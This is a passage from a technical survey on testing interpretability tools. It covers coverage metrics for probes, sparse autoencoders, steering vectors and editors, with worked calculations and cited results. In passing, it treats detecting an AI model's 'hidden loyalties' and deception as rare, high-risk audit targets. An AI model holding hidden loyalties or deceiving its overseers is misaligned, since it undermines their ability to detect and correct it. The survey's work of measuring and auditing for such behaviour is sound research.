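9. **Separate the judge from the labels.** Grade with a model that wrote neither the descriptions nor the examples, and have people check a sample. For behaviours, measure what the model does as well as what it writes about.
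10. **Report more than the average.** Give the held-in score, the held-out score at each distance, the gap and the spread between concepts. Calculate intervals by resampling concepts, or whole families where those were held out.

Other tools mainly need a different split. A probe is tested on varieties of a concept that were held out of its training data, and an activation oracle on held-out types of question. An SAE needs no split, only a list of concepts chosen independently of its dictionary.

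## Measuring how much of representation space a test covers

Even a well-designed split tests a tool on at most a few thousand concepts. The held-out score would be more informative alongside a measure of coverage, which is how much of the representation space, or of some list of concepts, the test reaches. Software engineers have tried to develop such a measure for neural networks since 2017, but most of their attempts have worked poorly.

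### Neuron coverage

Programmers often report code coverage, the share of a program's statements that run at least once during testing. DeepXplore, a testing method from 2017, applied the idea to neurons, the units that each compute one number in a layer:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input) / (all neurons)

The analogy is reasonable because a neuron that no test activates could hide a fault, just as a line of code that no test runs could. But full coverage is very easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon, 2019) cites an earlier experiment in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100% of the neurons. Sekhon needed only two images to activate every neuron in LeNet-1, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, because most images activate all of them. Further searching still found many images that LeNet-1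 and similar networks classified differently, so full coverage did not show that the tests had found all the errors.

Sekhon proposed a stricter measure, which takes two neurons in one layer and one in the next and checks whether the tests have produced every on-off combination of each pair among the three. Averaged over three small networks, ten random images scored 8.9% on this measure and 30.5% on neuron coverage. With 550 images chosen to raise coverage, the scores were 31% and 98.5%. Full coverage is much harder to reach on the stricter measure, but that alone doesn't make it better at predicting failures.

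In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested whether coverage predicts robustness to attacks that make small changes to an image to cause a wrong answer. They trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each with three such methods, and retrained each classifier separately on the altered images from each attack, which gave 75 more networks. Across the 100 networks, eight coverage measures had only a limited correlation with robustness, and raising coverage did not make the networks more robust.

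Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, blamed the threshold, which reduces each neuron's output to on or off and ignores how neurons vary together. Their replacement, neural coverage (NLC), uses the covariances between neurons. For a layer with *m* neurons whose outputs are *o*₁, …, *o*ₘ, it is

NLC = (1/*m*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(*o*ᵢ, *o*ⱼ)|,

and the score for a network is the sum over its layers. Yuan and colleagues report that NLC tracks the diversity of a test set, and that searching for inputs that raise it finds many errors.

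However, adding a test can lower NLC. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that outputs +10 and −10 on two tests, with a variance of 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues' fix was to update the score only when it rises, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. It stays at 100 if +10 and −10 come first, but rises from 25 to only 62.5 if +5 and −5 come first. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%.

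NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell when to stop. Yuan and colleagues assumed that more diverse test sets should have higher coverage, and they evaluated NLC by checking whether it ranked test sets that way. Kim and colleagues also object that diversity and coverage are different things.

A coverage measure should never fall when tests are added, should not depend on their order, and should have a known maximum. Neuron coverage meets all three conditions and still predicts little, so a measure for interpretability tools must also pass an empirical test.

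### Candidate measures

Let **w**₁, …, **w**ₙ be the directions of the tested concepts and **v** the direction of a new one, all of length 1. Let *P* be the projection onto the span of the tested directions, which is the set of all their weighted sums.

Variance explained is the share of the activations' variation that falls within that span. With Σ as the covariance of the activations, it is

tr(*P*Σ) / tr(Σ),

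where tr adds up the variances along all dimensions. The equivalent for an SAE is the explained variance of its reconstructions. Both count a concept by how often it occurs and how far it moves the activation. Suppose a concept occurs on one token in a million and, when it does, adds a component whose squared length equals the activations' total variance. Covering it would raise the score by about 0.0001 percentage points. And as the synthetic tests showed, an SAE can explain most of the variance while recovering almost none of the true features.

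The span share asks how much of the new direction lies within the span of the tested ones:

span share = ‖*P***v**‖²

This measure of coverage is 1 if some weighted sum of the tested directions equals **v**, and 0 if **v** is perpendicular to all of them. It is flawed because it ignores whether anyone knows the right weights, which they would need to use that sum.

One can instead look for a single tested direction close to the new one:

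nearest cosine = maxᵢ **w**ᵢ · **v**

The sign matters because a steering vector that points the wrong way has the opposite effect. This measure is stricter, but it ignores useful combinations and gives every dimension the same weight.

Both measures require **v**, which someone has to estimate from examples of the new concept. They can therefore be used to describe a held-out test, but not to anticipate problems with a concept nobody has thought of.

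A list measure avoids directions altogether. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, count the classes on a list that at least one feature can detect. As a share of the list, this is

list share = |{*c* : maxⱼ *A*ⱼ(*c*) ≥ τ}| / (number of classes),

where *A*ⱼ(*c*) is the AUROC of feature *j* as a detector for class *c*, and τ is a threshold such as 0.60. A feature that goes quiet whenever the class is present also counts, because they replace any AUROC *A* below 0.5 with 1 − *A*. The result can only be as good as the list.

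Another measure counts SAE features and so resembles neuron coverage. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, define feature activation coverage (FAC) as

FAC = (relevant features that a dataset activates) / (relevant features that a large reference collection activates).

FAC is the fraction of task-relevant SAE features that the test texts activate. A language model judges which features are relevant, and a text activates a feature if the feature's maximum strength across the text's tokens is above a threshold δ. Covering all SAE features takes much more text than covering all ordinary neurons. A feature active on a fraction *p* of tokens needs about 3/*p* random tokens for a 95% chance of appearing, so one that occurs once in a million tokens needs about three million. A high FAC doesn't show that the tool under test handled the concepts correctly, only that the texts activated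 their features. Concepts missing from the SAE are also left out of both the numerator and the denominator.

With a fixed reference set for Σ, all these measures meet Kim and colleagues' three conditions when someone adds test concepts or texts.

"Coverage" can also refer to a single feature. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, define "ontological coverage" using a tree of categories. They take the smallest category that contains every class a feature responds to, and compute the share of that category's classes that the feature responds to. A feature that responds to four of the five classes in a category scores 0.8. Of 491,520 SAE features from an image model, 479 scored above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random vectors. This is good evidence that some features match whole categories, such as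 whales or woodwind instruments. The result doesn't show how many categories have a matching feature, and a feature that responds to only one class automatically scores 1.

### An example in 2,304 dimensions

The span share and the nearest cosine can give opposite impressions of the same test. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 entries. Suppose the tested concepts and the new one all have random directions in this space.

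With 500 tested concepts, the span has 500 dimensions. We can rotate the axes so that the first 500 lie within the span, which changes no lengths or angles. The squared entries of **v** add up to 1, and since **v** is random, no axis is special, so each squared entry averages 1/2,304. The expected span share is therefore

500 / 2,304 = 21.7%.

The span share varies little between random directions, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. Each additional tested direction adds 1/2,304 to the share, until 2,304 directions span the whole space. With 16,000 concepts, about as many as AxBench has, the span share is 100%.

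For the nearest cosine, we can use the fact that the cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions is roughly normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. Here that is 1/√2,304 = 1/48, or about 0.021. The largest of *n* cosines has an even chance of staying below *c* if

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = ½,

where *q* is the chance that any one cosine exceeds *c*. For *n* = 16,000 this gives *q* ≈ 0.693/16,000 = 0.000043. A normal variable exceeds its mean by 3.93 standard deviations with that probability, so the typical nearest cosine is

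3.93 / 48 ≈ 0.08.

Ignoring the sign would raise it only to about 0.085. Benson and colleagues provide a check on this method in a much smaller space. They report that the closest of 1,024 random directions in 64 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.41, ignoring the sign. The normal approximation gives 0.42 for the same case.

| Random tested directions | Span share | Typical nearest cosine |
|---|---|---|
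| 500 | 21.7% | 0.06 |
| 2,304 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 16,000 | 100% | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 0.10 |

The nearest tested probe, with a cosine of 0.08 to **v**, is close to useless for detecting the new concept. If a probe along **v** separates examples with and without the concept by four standard deviations (an AUROC of 0.998), and the noise is the same in every direction, the nearest tested probe separates them by only about a third of a standard deviation (an AUROC of about 0.59).

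The span share of 100% is correct because some weighted sum of the 16,000 directions equals **v**. But finding the weights takes labelled examples of the new concept, and anyone who has those can fit a new probe instead. The span share therefore measures what a team could build from the tested directions after seeing the new concept, while the nearest cosine measures how well one of those directions would work beforehand.

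Adding more random directions would not solve the problem, because a test would need about 10¹⁴⁵ of them for the nearest one to have a typical cosine of 0.5.

### Real concepts come in clusters

Directions for related concepts are more similar than random directions are. For example, Luikham's directions for spontaneous and instructed fabrication had a cosine of 0.52. A test can therefore cover many concepts by including one concept related to each.

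As a simple model, suppose that concepts belong to families, and that each concept's direction is an equal mix of a part shared by the whole family and a part of its own, with all these parts perpendicular. Two members of the same family then have a cosine of 0.5, however many dimensions the space has. A new concept from a tested family will have a nearest cosine of about 0.5, while one from an untested family will have about 0.08 at best. If nine in ten new concepts come from tested families, the average is 0.46, which looks fairly good even though a tenth of the concepts are at about 0.08 or below. Researchers should therefore report the spread of the nearest cosines, especially the low end.

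Under this model, the number of concepts in a test is a poor measure of its coverage, because ten concepts from ten families would reach more of the space than a thousand from one family.

Real concept directions may also span fewer dimensions. If they all lay in the same 100 dimensions, a direction's nearest neighbor among 16,000 others would typically have a cosine of about 0.38 with it. Benson and colleagues found signs of such crowding in an SAE with 1,024 features. For five of the six directions along which the data varied most, the closest feature had a cosine of 0.51–0.79, well above the 0.41 expected from random directions. They suggest this happens because reconstruction rewards directions with large variance. An SAE's features may therefore crowd into some parts of the space and leave others nearly empty.

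Weighting each dimension by the covariance of the activations would improve the nearest cosine. A cosine weighted this way tracked transfer between deception probes much more closely than the ordinary cosine did.

### Lists of concepts, and what an untrained SAE can score

Benson and colleagues' results show how a list measure can mislead. They studied AlphaEarth, a Google DeepMind model that summarises a year of satellite data for each 10-metre square of land in 64 numbers. They trained SAEs with 1,024 features on these summaries, then counted how many of 159 classes from existing maps, such as "cropland", each representation could detect. PCA only rotates the 64 numbers to line up with their principal components.

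| Representation | Classes with AUROC ≥ 0.60 | Classes with AUROC ≥ 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Original 64 numbers | 151 | 147 |
| PCA | 153 | 143 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 146 | 126 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 140 | 116 |
| ReLU SAE | 111 | 87 |
| BatchTopK SAE with frozen random decoder | 129 | 110 |
| Untrained random dictionary | 120 | 88 |

The original numbers and their PCA version covered more classes than any SAE, but this doesn't mean they are easier to interpret. A typical original number responded to 12 of 20 broad groups of classes, so it could count towards many classes at once, while most SAE features responded to one group or none. The list share is higher for broad features, so it is a bad measure of whether a feature has a clear meaning, though it is acceptable for checking only whether the information is there.

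The untrained dictionary covered 120 classes, three quarters of the list, so an SAE that covers 140 has gained about 20 from training. That gain is uncertain because each row comes from a single run. At the stricter threshold, the untrained dictionary covered one more class than the trained ReLU SAE. The thresholds are also low, since a detector with an AUROC of 0.60 ranks a random positive example below a random negative one 40% of the time.

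Benson and colleagues point out that counting each feature only for its best class would give the SAEs an artificial lead, because the 64 original numbers could then cover at most 64 classes.

Larger dictionaries also produce more accidental matches, even when untrained. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* corrects for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size:

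adjusted score = (trained SAE's score) − (untrained SAE's score)

The paper then checks whether the matched features respond when the concept changes. It uses pairs of bird photographs edited to differ in one attribute, such as a plain or a spotted breast. If the matches are real, changing the breast from plain to spotted should switch the "spotted" features on and the "plain" features off. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero on this test, as expected.

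For TopK SAEs, the adjusted matching score on birds rose until the dictionary had 2,048 features, but the score on edited photographs peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes with one object removed, SAEs with better matching scores responded to the change no better, and sometimes worse. These SAEs were for image models, so the best dictionary size may differ for language models. But the result is a good reason to test whether features respond to a change in the concept before treating a high list share as coverage.

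### Do the measures predict performance?

FAC has the most encouraging result. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on different training sets to detect toxic requests. Performance had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of relevant SAE features that the data activated. Ordinary measures of text diversity, such as the variety of words, correlated only weakly with performance.

They also varied coverage directly by writing new examples for 30%, 60%, 90% or 100% of the features missing from the original data. Performance improved at each step, even when the total number of new examples stayed at 200. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because it rules out dataset size as the explanation. However, the experiment measured the coverage of a language model's training data. We would need a separate experiment to show that a test set with high FAC reveals more of an interpretability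 tool's failures.

Li and colleagues got their best results with a moderately high activation threshold. A low threshold let weak, noisy activations count as coverage, and a very high one left too few features to target.

Variance explained also predicted some failures when used on one input at a time. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, use the fraction of variance unexplained,

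FVU(*h*) = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / ‖*h* − **μ**‖²,

where *ĥ* is the SAE's reconstruction and **μ** is the average activation. An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and anything above 1 is worse than guessing the average. They steered CLIP, the image model, by amplifying the SAE features that were active on each picture, which can make it better at naming what the picture shows.

One SAE was trained on three image collections together. On the two collections with average FVUs of 0.21 and 0.44, steering raised accuracy by 3.56 and 3.09 percentage points. On the third, a collection of bird photographs, the FVU was 1.93 and steering lowered accuracy by 2.95 points. Training a tool on a kind of input therefore doesn't guarantee that the tool covers it.

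Chatzoudis and colleagues then used FVU as a safety check on six collections that the SAE had not seen. They steered an image only if its FVU was below the 99th percentile for training images from the two collections that the SAE reconstructed well. The table gives CLIP's accuracy in per cent.

| Collection | No steering | Steering every picture | Steering with the check | Pictures steered with the check |
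|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 24.87 | 18.57 | 24.87 | 0.1% |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.79 | 45.78 | 51.92 | 7.0% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.61 | 30.76 | 31.57 | 85.5% |
| Food101 | 80.72 | 81.06 | 80.70 | 0.9% |
| Flower102 | 63.70 | 64.11 | 64.34 | 22.7% |
| Caltech101 | 78.53 | 79.72 | 78.76 | 23.8% |

The check prevented the two large losses, on aircraft and scenes, mostly by switching steering off. It also lost most of the gain on Caltech101 and all of the small gain on Food101. With a stricter threshold, 54% of the satellite images were still steered, and accuracy was 30.39%, worse than when all of them were steered. FVU therefore didn't identify the satellite images that steering would harm. A high FVU is a useful warning sign, but a low FVU doesn't establish that steering is safe.

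Benson and colleagues tested a coverage measure based on distance. They fitted a simple model to predict a quantity from the satellite data in some locations, then tested it in locations increasingly unlike those. For each new location, they measured the distance to the five most similar locations used for fitting and checked whether larger distances went with larger errors. They compared distances between SAE features with distances between the original numbers.

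For tree height, the SAE distance ranked the errors better than the original distance in 77 of 88 tests on AlphaEarth and 75 of 88 on a second model. For ground elevation, it did no better in 47 and 39 of the 88 tests, respectively. So a measure that predicts errors for one quantity may not help with another, even with the same data and the same SAE. On AlphaEarth, an untrained random dictionary improved the tree-height results as much as the SAE did, so the learned features did not cause the gain.

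### Weighting coverage by use or by risk

All these measures assign weights, if only implicitly. Variance explained gives most weight to common concepts that change activations a lot. The share of listed concepts covered weights every entry equally, so splitting "animals" into fifty species makes animals count fifty times. The nearest cosine, averaged over random directions, gives most weight to parts of the space that real activations may never reach.

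Spreading tests evenly over the space also introduces a bias, because it devotes a lot of effort to unusual activations. That may be right for an audit but wrong for everyday steering. Ghosh and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a small set of activations for training SAEs. Random sampling keeps common activations common, while farthest-point sampling repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. Farthest-point sampling covered more of the space, but it preserved the language model's predictions less well and did worse on several tests of editing. However, it led to more accurate written descriptions of the features in 79% of comparisons.

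A team could instead choose the weights openly. Let *s*(*c*) be 1 if the tool passes its test on concept *c* and 0 if it fails, let *u*(*c*) be how often users will need the concept, and let *r*(*c*) be the cost of a failure. Then

weighted coverage = Σ *u*(*c*) *r*(*c*) *s*(*c*) / Σ *u*(*c*) *r*(*c*).

Setting every *r* to 1 weights concepts by use alone, which can give a very different coverage figure from weighting them by risk. Suppose a detector handles sentiment, which accounts for 90% of its uses, but misses hidden loyalties, which account for 0.1%. On these two concepts, its coverage by use is 99.9%. If missing a hidden loyalty is a thousand times as harmful as misjudging a sentiment, its coverage by risk is 47%.

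For a product that lets users adjust a model's style, it makes sense to weight each concept by how often it is used, because the weighted score then predicts how often a request will work. An auditor should weight by risk instead, because the behaviours that matter most in an audit are rare, and their frequency is unknown in a model that nobody has audited. How harmful it would be to miss each behaviour is a matter of judgement, so the auditor should publish the unweighted results for each concept and show how the total changes under other reasonable weights.

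### Matching the measure to the tool

The tools generalize in different ways, so no single measure suits all of them. The table lists what seems to be the best available measure for each.

| Tool | Suggested measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Covariance-weighted cosine to the nearest fitted variety | Varieties that nobody has labelled |
| Sparse autoencoder | Share of an independent list detected, minus an untrained SAE's share | Concepts absent from the list |
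| Steering vector | Share of a list of other concepts checked for side effects | Changes in unlisted concepts |
| Editor that accepts descriptions | Similarity of each new description to the nearest training description | Similar descriptions that need different edits |
| Activation verbalizer | Share of question types and planted concepts tested | Concepts unlike the planted ones |

A geometric measure of coverage would be misleading for steering vectors, because a vector can affect even concepts whose directions are perpendicular to it. The only safe way to find out which concepts a vector affects is to measure its effect on them.

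Editors such as FLAS have a description of each concept rather than a fixed direction for it. An embedding model, which turns text into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together, can find the training description nearest to a new concept's description before anyone runs the editor. This is the only measure in the table that works without examples of the new concept.

Counting activated features could be misleading for verbalizers, because FAC would probably count "leaf" as covered even for the oracle that had a blind spot for that word.

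FAC is more useful as a check on test inputs. If the new inputs used to test a probe or an editor activate only a small share of the features that ordinary text activates, the test is probably too narrow. The SAE used for this check should not be the tool under test, because an SAE can't be used to detect concepts it has no features for.

### Checking a measure against held-out failures

Before relying on a coverage measure, researchers should show that it predicts failures on concepts that were not used to choose it. They can do this by comparing each held-out concept's coverage, *m*(*c*), with the tool's score on that concept, *s*(*c*). If the measure works, concepts with low coverage should tend to have low scores.

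Researchers also have to rule out simpler explanations for the correlation. Some concepts are hard for any method, so the analysis should control for prompting's score on the same concept. It should also test whether the measure predicts failures better than a plain count of related training examples, because otherwise the more elaborate measure adds nothing.

Estimating a rank correlation across concepts requires many concepts. If there is no real relationship, the correlation across *K* independent concepts has a standard error of about 1/√(*K* − 1), which is 0.33 for ten concepts, 0.10 for 100 and 0.045 for 500. A correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance in a study with ten held-out concepts.

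An auditor needs to know whether the measure identifies the worst cases, and a correlation over all concepts may still not show this. Researchers could take the tenth of concepts with the lowest coverage and count how many of the tool's failures fall among them. If the measure were useless, about 10% would. Researchers should then add training concepts near the poorly covered ones and check whether the tool's scores on the poorly covered concepts improve, because Dong and colleagues' results show that raising a coverage score need not improve anything else.

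Much of the data for such a test already exists. Jin and colleagues scored FLAS on 500 held-out concepts after training it on nearly all the rest of AxBench. Someone could measure how far each held-out description is from its nearest neighbour in the training set and compare that distance with FLAS's score on the concept. If scores fall as distance grows, the slope would roughly predict scores for descriptions farther away than any in the test. If they don't, either FLAS handles unfamiliar descriptions well or similarity of wording is the wrong measure, and a test on concepts from an unrelated source could help tell which.
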